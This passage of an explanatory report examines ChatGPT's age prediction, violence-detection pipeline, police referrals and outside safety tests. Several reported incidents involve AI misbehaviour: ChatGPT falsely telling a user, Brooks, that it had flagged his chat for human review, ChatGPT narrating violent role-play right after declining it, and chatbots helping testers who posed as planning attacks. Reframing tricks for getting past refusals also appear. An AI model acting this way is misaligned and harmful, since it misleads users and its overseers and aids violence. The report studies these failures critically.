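The under-18 experience then has 135,000 users, and the share who are really adults is

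*45,000 ÷ (90,000 + 45,000) = 1/3*

So a third of the users the system labelled as teenagers are adults. It was right about 95% of adults, but there are so many adults that the other 5% is still a lot of people.

OpenAI could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence before it moves an account. A model of this kind typically gives each account a score, and the developer treats users who score above a chosen threshold as minors. A higher threshold means that fewer adults are wrongly treated as minors, but more minors are missed. The table illustrates this tradeoff for the same million accounts, again with invented figures.

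| Threshold | Minors placed in the teen version | Minors missed | Adults placed in the teen version | Adults' share of the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 97% of minors, 15% of adults) | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |
| Medium (flags 90% of minors, 5% of adults) | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| High (flags 70% of minors, 1% of adults) | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one identifies 7,000 more minors and restricts 90,000 more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm is done by missing a minor and by restricting an adult. OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases favours a low threshold, but the company hasn't published the threshold it uses. OpenAI has a commercial reason not to set it too low, because it shows no ads to people in the teen version.

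Only better signals can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI may have improved the signals when it strengthened the system in October, but it could also have caught more minors by just lowering the threshold.

The example above overstates the share of flagged users who are minors, because it assumes the system has to find every minor. Many teenagers give their real age, so OpenAI doesn't need to predict it. Suppose half of the 100,000 minors do so. The system then has to find the other 50,000 among 950,000 accounts with a stated adult age. At the medium threshold, it catches 45,000 of them but also flags 45,000 adults, so half of the people it flags are adults.

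Repeated checks give the system more chances to spot a teenager whose first week of chats looked like an adult's, but also more chances to mistake an adult for a teenager. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of adults at random, about 5% would have been flagged at least once after five checks. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the same person's habits tend to produce similar scores each time.

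### What is known about the real error rates

OpenAI gave no error rate when it announced, rolled out or strengthened the system. The best-known figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which, according to The Decoder, reported in March 2026 that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. Sherwood News gave the same figure but relied on the same Journal report, so it isn't independent evidence.

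The figure became public because OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic content, and people inside the company worried that minors would gain access to it. OpenAI postponed the feature. When the system mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor also avoids the teen limits on weapons information.

The Decoder also put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. At a 12% error rate, the system would have misclassified around 12 million of them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that OpenAI claimed over 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September. Minors would then make up a little under a tenth of weekly users, so the invented 10% above is probably not far off, although the comparison is rough because the two counts are six months apart.

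It is unclear from either account whether the 12% figure covers all minors or only those who claimed to be adults. If it covers all minors and half gave their real age, the system missed 24% of the other half. Both accounts also omit the share of adults misclassified as minors. The 12% figure means little without that rate, because OpenAI could bring the 12% down to zero by treating everyone as a minor.

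An average error rate also doesn't show which minors the system misses. People's habits don't suddenly change on their 18th birthday, so any such system will struggle to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A 12% error rate would be much less worrying if most of the missed minors were 17 than if many were 13.

The most detailed outside test gives reason to worry about younger teenagers. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute posed as young adolescents on several accounts with a stated age of 19. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camp, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission. Some told ChatGPT that they were 13.

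ChatGPT didn't move any of the accounts to the teen version. Its replies acknowledged that the user was a minor and gave the correct age, but the testers saw no additional safeguards. This is probably because OpenAI uses one model to write ChatGPT's replies and another to classify accounts. The help page lists "general topics" among the signals, so a single sentence giving the user's age may have little effect on the classification.

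The Youth AI Safety Institute warns that parents might see a reply suited to a 13-year-old and assume that the teen protections are on. The account settings would be a better guide, because they show the category ChatGPT is using.

If the system missed only 12% of such accounts, the chance of its missing three in a row would be less than one in 500, assuming the results were independent. But the testers ran all the accounts in a similar way, so one weakness could explain every miss. The accounts were also new, and the testers used them during school hours as well as after school, whereas a real pupil's account would often show months of use with a gap during lessons. The test suggests that the system is slow to react to new accounts, but it doesn't measure how many established teenage users the system misses.

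The test also ended on 28 September, before OpenAI announced the stronger version. Repeating it would show whether the October changes made a difference.

There is less evidence about adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported during the global rollout that ChatGPT had put some adults in the teen version, which frustrated them. These complaints prove that the error happens but not how often, because people whom ChatGPT classified correctly had no reason to complain.

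Other research is only indirectly relevant. In November 2025, two months before the age prediction rollout began, the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls with a simulated teenager's account and found weaknesses in how the company established age, according to TechRepublic. TechRepublic also reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia that it believed belonged to under-16s. That figure shows how many people an age rule can affect, but not how many of them were 16 or over.

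Australia has also run an official Age Assurance Technology Trial. Biometric Update, a trade publication, says the trial and the international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 helped to standardise the field's vocabulary. The publication describes OpenAI's method as "age inference". Software that infers age from topics and hours of use relies on different evidence from software that judges age from a face, so a low error rate for facial software wouldn't show that age inference works.

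OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how often the system mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults among users who say they are adults, broken down by age. It would need a sample of users whose true age it knew. People who verify their age through Persona would be a poor sample on their own, because many of them verify to correct a wrong prediction. As Rijo points out, OpenAI hasn't committed to including error rates for age prediction in its Community Safety Report.

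### The privacy cost

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that when its principles conflict, "we prioritize teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom". An adult whom age prediction misclassifies as under 18 has less freedom in ChatGPT until they verify their age, which requires giving up some privacy.

The adults in TechRadar's report objected to handing over personal information to undo someone else's mistake. The request may feel especially intrusive under the teen limits. A hunter whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager has to send a selfie or an ID to an outside company before he can get a full answer about his rifle. Persona's seven-day deletion period limits how long the image is at risk of a leak, but he still has to trust both companies to keep their promises.

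The analysis of people's habits affects many more users, including adults whom OpenAI never misclassifies. To estimate their age, OpenAI has to process when they use ChatGPT and what they talk about. It collects little new information for this, but it uses what it already has to draw a conclusion they didn't ask for. People who talk to ChatGPT about their health or their marriage may reasonably dislike that, even if the program only looks at general topics.

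OpenAI's best defence of age prediction is that treating everyone as underage until they verify that they are an adult would be worse for privacy. The Youth AI Safety Institute recommended that approach, which would close the gap its testers found because typing in a false age would no longer work. But in the invented example, all 900,000 adults would have to verify their age to get the adult version, compared with only the 45,000 misclassified adults under age prediction at the medium threshold.

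Tech Policy Press doubts that teen safety and privacy have to conflict, but calls the view that they do "not entirely wrong". OpenAI could reduce the conflict without weakening the teen limits by offering verification to every adult who would rather not have their habits analysed, and by asking Persona to report only whether someone is over 18. At present OpenAI may also receive the person's date of birth, which it doesn't need to decide whether an adult can have a full answer about a lock or a rifle.

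## What happens when a chat shows signs of violence?

When OpenAI's software detects signs of violence in a chat, ChatGPT may answer more cautiously or end the conversation. OpenAI's staff may then review the account, close it and, in the most serious cases, report the user to the police. All of this can happen to users of any age.

The steps don't have to come in that order. A detailed threat could go straight to human review, and the police may never hear about someone whose chats ChatGPT keeps ending. The automatic steps are part of the October package, but human review, bans and police referrals predate it.

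### From the first flag to a closed account

The detection tools OpenAI listed in April include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "possible threat" and "no threat", and reasoning models, which can assess a longer passage. OpenAI also uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. This works well for known images of child abuse, but no equivalent list exists for violent intent, because the same sentence can be a threat, a joke or a line from a novel.

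The classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Çıtak (2025) reported in *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* that users can stop OpenAI from training its models on their chats but can't opt out of safety monitoring.

Under the October rules, warning signs in a user's recent chats will make ChatGPT more careful with information that could be misused. For example, a man who has spent a week writing angrily about a colleague might get a shorter answer to a question about hunting knives, even if nobody at OpenAI has read his chats. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI doesn't define "warning signs".

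ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Published reports don't say how many ended chats lead to a pause or how long the pause lasts. OpenAI lets people appeal its "enforcement decisions", but it is unclear whether those include pauses.

Ending a chat could interrupt a conversation that was feeding someone's obsession, but it could also cut off a person who was looking for help. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts about hurting others that horrify them and that they don't wish to act on. They may return to the subject repeatedly for reassurance, and could take an ended chat as proof that they are dangerous. OpenAI says it is developing these measures with experts in mental health and violence prevention. The effect of ending a chat will depend largely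 on whether ChatGPT's last message directs the person to someone who can help.

When the software flags a chat or an account, trained staff are supposed to review the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. If they ban the user, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, but the safeguard against new accounts failed in the Tumbler Ridge case.

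Users can't rely on ChatGPT to tell them whether a chat has been flagged for human review. Fortune (2025) described a man named Brooks, who realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions. ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review "as a high-severity incident", but it hadn't, according to an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee. Someone who tells ChatGPT that a friend is planning an attack therefore shouldn't assume that anyone will hear about it, even if ChatGPT promises to pass it on.

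### When OpenAI contacts the police

OpenAI investigates more closely only the small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI can report a user who hasn't named a target, a weapon and a date. It calls its criteria "flexible" because a person may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT all three. Suppose a man writes that he has said goodbye to his friends and that his co-workers will soon be sorry they laughed at him. He hasn't mentioned a weapon or a date, but OpenAI's investigators could still decide that the risk was serious enough to report.

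OpenAI still requires a risk to be both imminent and credible before it reports a user, as it did in 2025 when it decided against reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The main published change is in how much a user must say for OpenAI to conclude that a risk meets both conditions. OpenAI says it would report the attacker's first account today, so it must now either read similar conversations as more urgent or interpret "imminent" more loosely. It hasn't published a definition of "imminent" in hours, days or weeks.

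### What fixation and leakage can predict

OpenAI refers to users "fixating" on violence, which resembles a term from *threat assessment*, or judging whether a person who has caused concern is likely to attack. In 2012, the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues described eight *warning behaviours*, which are changes in a person's conduct that can suggest a growing risk of planned violence. Two are especially relevant to chat records.

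*Fixation* is an increasingly unhealthy preoccupation with a person or a cause. Assessors look for someone who returns to the subject more and more often, in an angrier or more rigid way, often while their work or relationships deteriorate. A strong interest isn't enough, since a student who asks about one war every day for a month is probably researching a dissertation.

ChatGPT's records could show the repetition and the anger, but they won't show that someone has lost a job or stopped seeing friends unless the person mentions it. OpenAI also seems to use the word "fixation" more broadly, since its rule covers fixation on violence itself as well as on a particular person or cause. That could include many horror writers and people who follow true crime.

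*Leakage* is when someone reveals to a third party that they intend to harm a target. It can be deliberate or accidental, and it can be a remark to a friend, a diary entry or an online post. Telling ChatGPT about a planned attack fits this definition reasonably well, although many people probably think of a chatbot as more like a private diary than a friend who might tell someone.

In 2018 the FBI published a study of 63 active shooters who attacked in the United States between 2000 and 2013. On average, each had shown four or five concerning behaviours that other people could notice. 56% had leaked their intention to commit violence. This supports looking for leakage, but even a perfect leakage detector would have missed the other 44%. Those who leaked had often done so to people they knew, and might not have told a chatbot.

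The figure also doesn't measure how likely someone who leaks is to attack. The FBI studied the earlier behavior of people who had attacked, whereas OpenAI has to work out which people who say alarming things will attack. Far more people make violent remarks than commit mass shootings, so the share of leakers who go on to attack must be tiny, even though more than half of attackers leaked. The FBI's researchers cautioned that no single warning sign or checklist can identify a future shooter.

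Threat assessors use warning behaviours to decide which cases deserve attention and then look for more information. They might ask relatives what has changed, find out whether the person has a gun and offer help. OpenAI's staff can read months of conversation, which few assessors can do, but they generally can't make those enquiries.

### Why a good classifier still flags mostly innocent people

An invented example shows how much work the classifier leaves for human reviewers. Suppose OpenAI has 1.2 billion users and one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning an attack. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

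- *Planning an attack:* 1,200 × 0.9 = 1,080 flagged, and 120 missed.
- *Everyone else:* about 1.2 billion × 0.001 = about 1.2 million flagged.

Only about one flag in 1,100 is a real case. Age prediction has the same base-rate problem, but it is far more severe here because people planning attacks are much rarer than teenagers.

If OpenAI reported every flag, police forces around the world would have to look into more than a million innocent people to find 1,080 dangerous ones. Ignoring every flag would make the classifier useless, so the outcome depends on the people who review the flags. Suppose they work in two stages, and each stage keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

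| Stage (invented figures) | People planning an attack | Innocent people | Share who are planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | 1,080 | About 1,200,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| After the first human review | 972 | About 12,000 | About 1 in 13 |
| After the closer investigation | 875 | About 120 | About 7 in 8 |

By the end, most of the reports to the police concern real threats, but 325 of the 1,200 people planning attacks have been missed, 205 of them by reviewers.

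These reviewers are probably better than real ones could be, because the calculation assumes that each stage makes its mistakes independently. In practice, a short story that a classifier flags as a confession may also look like one to a reviewer and to an investigator who reads the same messages. A second reader helps most when they have new information, such as an earlier chat in which the user outlined the plot.

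At five minutes each, 1.2 million first reviews would take 100,000 hours. OpenAI could reduce the hours by raising the classifier's threshold, but would then miss more real cases. It could also use a reasoning model to sort the flags before anyone reads them, which would make the reviewers' workload manageable but leave more of the decision to software.

The automatic steps happen without this human review. If ChatGPT ended every chat the invented classifier flagged, about 1.2 million innocent people would lose a conversation. That is a much smaller harm than a police visit, so OpenAI can reasonably end chats on weaker evidence. A pause is more serious for someone who uses ChatGPT for work, so it would be worth having a person check first.

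### The people who read the chats

In August 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI described its reviewers as a "small team" with the power to ban accounts, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing material. A former worker, whom the investigation calls Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. The investigation appears to have run first in the British newspaper *The Observer*.

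If the team can't keep up, a warning that waits in a queue for a week may be useless by the time anyone reads it, because OpenAI requires an imminent risk before it calls the police. In that case, shortening the queue would also help more than slightly improving the classifier, which would only add real cases to the backlog. But Sarah was describing a job she had already left, and OpenAI may have hired more reviewers since. In April, OpenAI described reviewers' training and the limits on their access to users' information, but didn't say how many reviewers there were or how quickly they worked.

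The reviewers don't always make the final decision. Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts tied to violent ChatGPT*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, says that staff had urged the company to notify the police about violent conversations and that leaders did not always do so. This matches what is known of the Tumbler Ridge case. So a larger or better-trained team would help only if managers acted on its advice.

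*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people other than safety reviewers also read ChatGPT users' prompts to help OpenAI improve its models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. This work has a different purpose from looking for threats, but the distinction may not matter much to users judging how private their chats are.

### More than 200 referrals

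OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is a little over two a day, or about one for every six million of its weekly users. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

Rijo points out that OpenAI gave few details about the figure. It didn't say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many people its staff investigated but decided not to report. It also gave no total for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether it has become more willing to contact the police since Tumbler Ridge.

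The figure of 200 police referrals is hard to judge without knowing the outcomes. If the police found a real danger in 180 cases, OpenAI's reviewers are very accurate. If they found a real danger in only 20, as many as 180 people may have had to explain themselves to the police because of something they typed to a chatbot. That might still be acceptable if the 20 included several planned murders, but the public would need to know.

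OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories. The first concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Investigators accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

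His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the messages the farmer wrote, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a message like "I would do it at night" could be part of a plan to kill someone or an answer to a question about when to spray a field. The replies could also show whether ChatGPT introduced the subject of violence, encouraged it or tried to talk him out of it. OpenAI says its own reviewers look at the surrounding conversation because a single message can be misleading. The same reasoning applies to the police and the courts, which can lock someone up.

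If the lawyer is right, OpenAI may have left out the replies to limit how much it disclosed. But ChatGPT's answers are central to the lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of encouraging violence, so the company has an interest in who sees them. There is no evidence that this interest influenced what it sent to the FBI. Rijo's account of the case is third-hand, taken from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC.

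The dates suggest that the farmer's case was not one of the 200 referrals. If the authorities had held him for 54 days by 13 August, they detained him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. The case can still show that a referral may lead to an arrest on another continent, but not how well the third-quarter referrals worked. Whether the farmer's referral prevented a killing depends on an accusation that he disputes.

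According to Rijo, the second story comes from the Florida television station WPBF and is about cyberstalking in South Palm Beach. Cyberstalking means using the internet to harass or threaten someone repeatedly. If OpenAI counts such cases among its referrals, the total covers much more than planned mass attacks. Referring these cases may well be a good thing, because a stalker usually has a particular victim whom the police can warn and protect. But including them makes the total harder to read as a count of the "violent plots" OpenAI has found.

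### Privacy and the case for earlier warnings

Referrals differ from search warrants, the usual way police get private messages. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. Investigators were already looking for the person who ran several websites with images of child sexual abuse, and they wanted OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user. US investigators must convince a judge that they have good reason to search before they can get a warrant. With a referral, OpenAI searches everyone's chats, decides whose are alarming and gives them to the police without first having to convince anyone outside the company.

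A mistake can do lasting damage. OpenAI has acknowledged that an unexpected police visit can be distressing. It can also be dangerous if the person is in a mental health crisis or officers arrive expecting an armed attacker. The risks also vary by country, and OpenAI hasn't explained what it does when a user's government might use a report as an excuse to punish them for their opinions.

Monitoring can also discourage people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they are too ashamed to tell a doctor. If they learn that OpenAI might call the police, they may tell nobody, and ChatGPT couldn't then calm them down or persuade them to get help. The size of this effect is unknown, and it is easy to exaggerate because OpenAI reports so few of its users.

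However, waiting until a threat is imminent can mean waiting too long. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the shooting. In the FBI's study, most shooters whose planning time researchers could establish had planned for at least a week. A warning during that time would give the police a chance to talk to the person's family, check whether there are guns in the house and arrange psychiatric care, while a warning on the morning of the attack would only let them try to stop it by force.

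OpenAI's requirement that a threat be credible protects people who are joking, writing fiction or letting off steam. Its requirement that the threat also be imminent screens out people who mean what they say but aren't ready to act. If OpenAI wants to warn the police earlier, it would make more sense to relax the imminence requirement than the credibility one. It could then report a detailed and believable threat against a particular school even if the attack seemed months away, while still ignoring vague anger. But people often change their minds over several months, so more of these reports would concern someone who was never going to attack.

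OpenAI can also contact someone other than the police. It already alerts parents with linked accounts when it bans a teenager over violence. In April it said it would soon let adults choose a *trusted contact*, whom OpenAI could notify if the user seemed to need support. A brother or close friend may know right away whether a message was a joke, and a call from them is far less frightening than a visit from the police. But OpenAI presented the feature as a source of support and didn't say whether it would use the feature for threats against others. Notifying a relative would also be risky when the threat is against the family. In the Brazilian case, the alleged target was the user's own son, and his relatives might have been in danger or might have been the only people able to protect him quickly.

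OpenAI could weaken some of the privacy objections without changing how many referrals it makes. It could include ChatGPT's side of the conversation in each referral, tell the police how confident its reviewers were, and tell users it had reported them once doing so would no longer put anyone at risk. An innocent person would then at least have a chance to correct the record. None of these changes would delay an urgent warning.

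### Does OpenAI have a legal duty to report threats?

US federal law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it on their services. It does not require them to search for it, although *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times, says the law required OpenAI's investigators to do so.

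No comparable federal rule requires a chatbot company to report a user who seems likely to commit violence. The Stored Communications Act restricts when the companies it covers can disclose the contents of people's messages, but it allows voluntary disclosure in emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. How far the Act applies to chatbot conversations is less certain, because Congress wrote it in 1986 with messages between people in mind.

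Courts could create a duty without a new law. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. The best known comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

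The ruling only partly fits OpenAI's situation. A therapist is trained to assess patients and knows each of them, while OpenAI has more than a billion users and reads very few of their conversations. But its staff did read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats and considered whether to call the police. A court could decide that a company has no duty to find every dangerous user but must act with reasonable care once its own investigators have identified one. OpenAI would then not be responsible for the 120 people the classifier missed in the invented example.

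British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police about the flagged conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised. If the province wins, AI companies may report more threats even if no statute requires it, because staying silent could cost them a great deal of money.

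Canadian officials had already pressed OpenAI directly. They met with the company after the shooting and were disappointed that it brought no new safety measures, according to Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software. OpenAI said it would return with more concrete proposals, and later in February it promised stronger protocols for contacting the police. But these protocols were the company's own commitments, and it can change its policies. For this reason, Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants legislators to require AI companies to report violent threats.

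Legislators writing a Canadian law of this kind would have to decide what companies must report. They could require reports of imminent threats only, which would turn OpenAI's present policy into a legal obligation but might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. They could instead require reports of every credible threat against an identifiable person or place. They would also have to decide whether companies must search for threats or only report the ones they find. Companies that only had to report threats they knew about might look less carefully, but a duty to search would make monitoring private conversations compulsory.

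The penalties would matter as much as the threshold. If a company faced a large fine for missing a threat but none for reporting an innocent person, its safest choice would be to report almost everyone its software flagged. In the invented example, the police would then receive more than a million names instead of about 1,000, and would have to do the reviewers' work themselves. A law could discourage this by protecting companies that miss a threat despite careful review, and by requiring a trained person to read a conversation before the company sends it to the police.

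## Do the protections work when outsiders test them?

Outside testers have found serious gaps in ChatGPT's protections for teenagers and in how it responds to people who seem to be planning violence. But the main tests came before OpenAI announced its new limits on 30 October 2026, so they measured only the earlier protections.

When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, child-safety experts disagreed about how promising it was. But all those interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* thought it needed extensive independent testing before anyone could recommend it to families.

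### The same prompts before and after the launch

On 7 October, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five ratings. It asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could offer them a safe version.

The institute tested ChatGPT before the launch, between 13 July and 17 August. After the launch, its testers checked that their accounts had the new teen features and repeated the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September. They sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. In the first round they used paid accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account, and others registered to 17-year-olds with no link. In the second they added free accounts and other ages. They mostly kept the default settings, and ChatGPT never asked them to prove their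 age.

Repeating the prompts makes it easier to see what changed, but OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September, so the teen features may not explain every difference. The testers also worked only from the San Francisco area, left out voice and images, and didn't measure how often scorers agreed.

Several protections held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, repeated a refused question about self-harm under innocent pretexts such as a school project. The institute concluded that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate self-harm in its tests. That is encouraging because the Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly got around some refusals by reframing her requests.

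The learning features were much easier to get around. During Study Hours set by a parent, a teenager could delete a short tag from a message to get ordinary answers, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. With Study Mode off, it showed a homework reminder in 91% of the 80 runs but did the homework in all of them. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it deliberately let teenagers leave Study Mode during these hours. The institute had tested whether the feature could keep teenagers in Study Mode, which OpenAI says it never intended.

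ChatGPT also still talked like a friend. The testers sent 168 prompts about relationships and growing up to accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers were functionally identical to those from before the launch. There was no meaningful difference between the answers for the two ages either. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new version didn't behave very differently from the old one, and that parents wouldn't be able to tell.

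### Help for teenagers in a crisis

The rating depended heavily on whether ChatGPT directed teenagers in trouble to someone who could help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows what ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts contained on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the answer contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
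|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT suggested none of the three resources for 26% of the prompts after the launch, compared with 23% before. The difference is only about six prompts out of 201, so it is weak evidence that the launch made things worse overall. Hotline referrals fell by more, about 20 prompts, and changed sharply on some subjects. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

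The institute's clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound, and sometimes better than before. But after the launch, only 13% of ChatGPT's answers to these prompts included at least one question, down from nearly all of them before. ChatGPT had often asked these questions to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger.

OpenAI replied that its own larger data set showed hotline resources appearing more often for under-18 users during the period. Both claims could be true, because the institute repeated a fixed set of prompts, whereas OpenAI's data came from real use. Hotlines could have appeared more often there because more teenagers were in crisis or because ChatGPT offered them unnecessarily. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't need one. To settle the disagreement, OpenAI would have to publish how often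 ChatGPT provided a hotline in chats that needed one.

The institute wanted ChatGPT to provide a suitable resource at least 95% of the time in the five categories of harm it considered most serious. ChatGPT fell short in three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect a loss of contact with reality. It had also missed the standard before the launch. The "Unacceptable Risk" rating therefore mainly reflects missed crises, not a finding that ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous instructions.

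Common Sense Media (2026) had broader criticism of another chatbot, xAI's Grok, reporting in January that it frequently produced sexual and violent material and was poor at identifying users under 18.

### The missing parental alerts

To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers posed as four teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. No parent's account received an alert.

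When OpenAI reviewed the institute's draft, it objected that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It later added this requirement to a help page. The institute checked its accounts and found that testers had linked some for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but didn't say how many accounts were in each group, so it's hard to judge how strong its evidence is.

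Alerts did arrive during the institute's longer tests. Before the launch, one parent's account received two alerts, the first three hours after the first serious disclosure and the second three days after it. After the launch, another parent's account received two, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, and OpenAI sent no more as the crisis conversations continued.

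The institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying chats rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. OpenAI's explanation also fits much of the evidence, because the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks and were probably fully linked. Testers could help separate the two explanations by linking an account, using it only for homework for a week, and then making one explicit disclosure. An alert would count against the institute's explanation, while no alerts on several such accounts would count against OpenAI's.

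Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts on the evening they become worried may hear nothing for the first few hours. In the institute's tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

OpenAI raised a similar objection about age prediction. The institute's testers had posed as young teenagers on adult accounts for seven days without ChatGPT moving them to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra content protections in the meantime. If a prediction can take that long, the test was too short to show that the system would never have caught the accounts, but a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 could also spend two weeks without the teen limits on weapons information. OpenAI's claim about extra protections is harder to reconcile with the results,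 because the testers saw none.

OpenAI also disputed the assessment as a whole, calling the findings "inaccurate" because most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain the missing alerts on the new accounts, but not the crisis answers or the friendly tone, which don't depend on a parent's account.

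Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses its industry funding in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) and says it has full editorial independence. An institute with that funding has little obvious reason to be harsh on OpenAI, but a group that campaigns for children's safety may set a stricter standard than other reviewers would.

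### What the assessment found on violence

Only a small part of the assessment concerned violence. The testers tried violent role-play, but they didn't ask for practical information about weapons or for help with an attack. They also didn't test the alerts for violent activity.

OpenAI bans violent role-play with teenagers, including non-graphic scenes, but ChatGPT didn't always follow the ban in tests. When testers asked for a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined to role-play it, then began narrating it in the next sentence. In another test, it promised to keep a shooting at a carnival non-graphic, then played a father protecting his daughter. Testers had gotten past this rule in the same way before the launch.

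Neither scene appears to have contained anything useful to an attacker, so the direct harm was probably small. But it would matter a great deal if ChatGPT also stated a limit and then ignored it when asked about past mass attacks, for example by saying it won't reconstruct a shooting and then describing the attacker's equipment. Testers should therefore read the whole answer instead of counting every answer that opens with a refusal as a success.

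### Tests with users who seem to be planning an attack

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, examined this more directly in a joint investigation with CNN. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested 10 chatbots in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

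The researchers used one account in the United States and one in Ireland, and analysed more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. They posed as users who had already shown an interest in violence, then asked about places to attack and weapons to use. GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, reported that eight of the 10 chatbots tested helped in more than half of their responses.

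The table combines that result with the more precise rates in Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* and a report by the technology site DIGIT.

| Chatbot | Response to users who seemed to plan violence |
|---|---|
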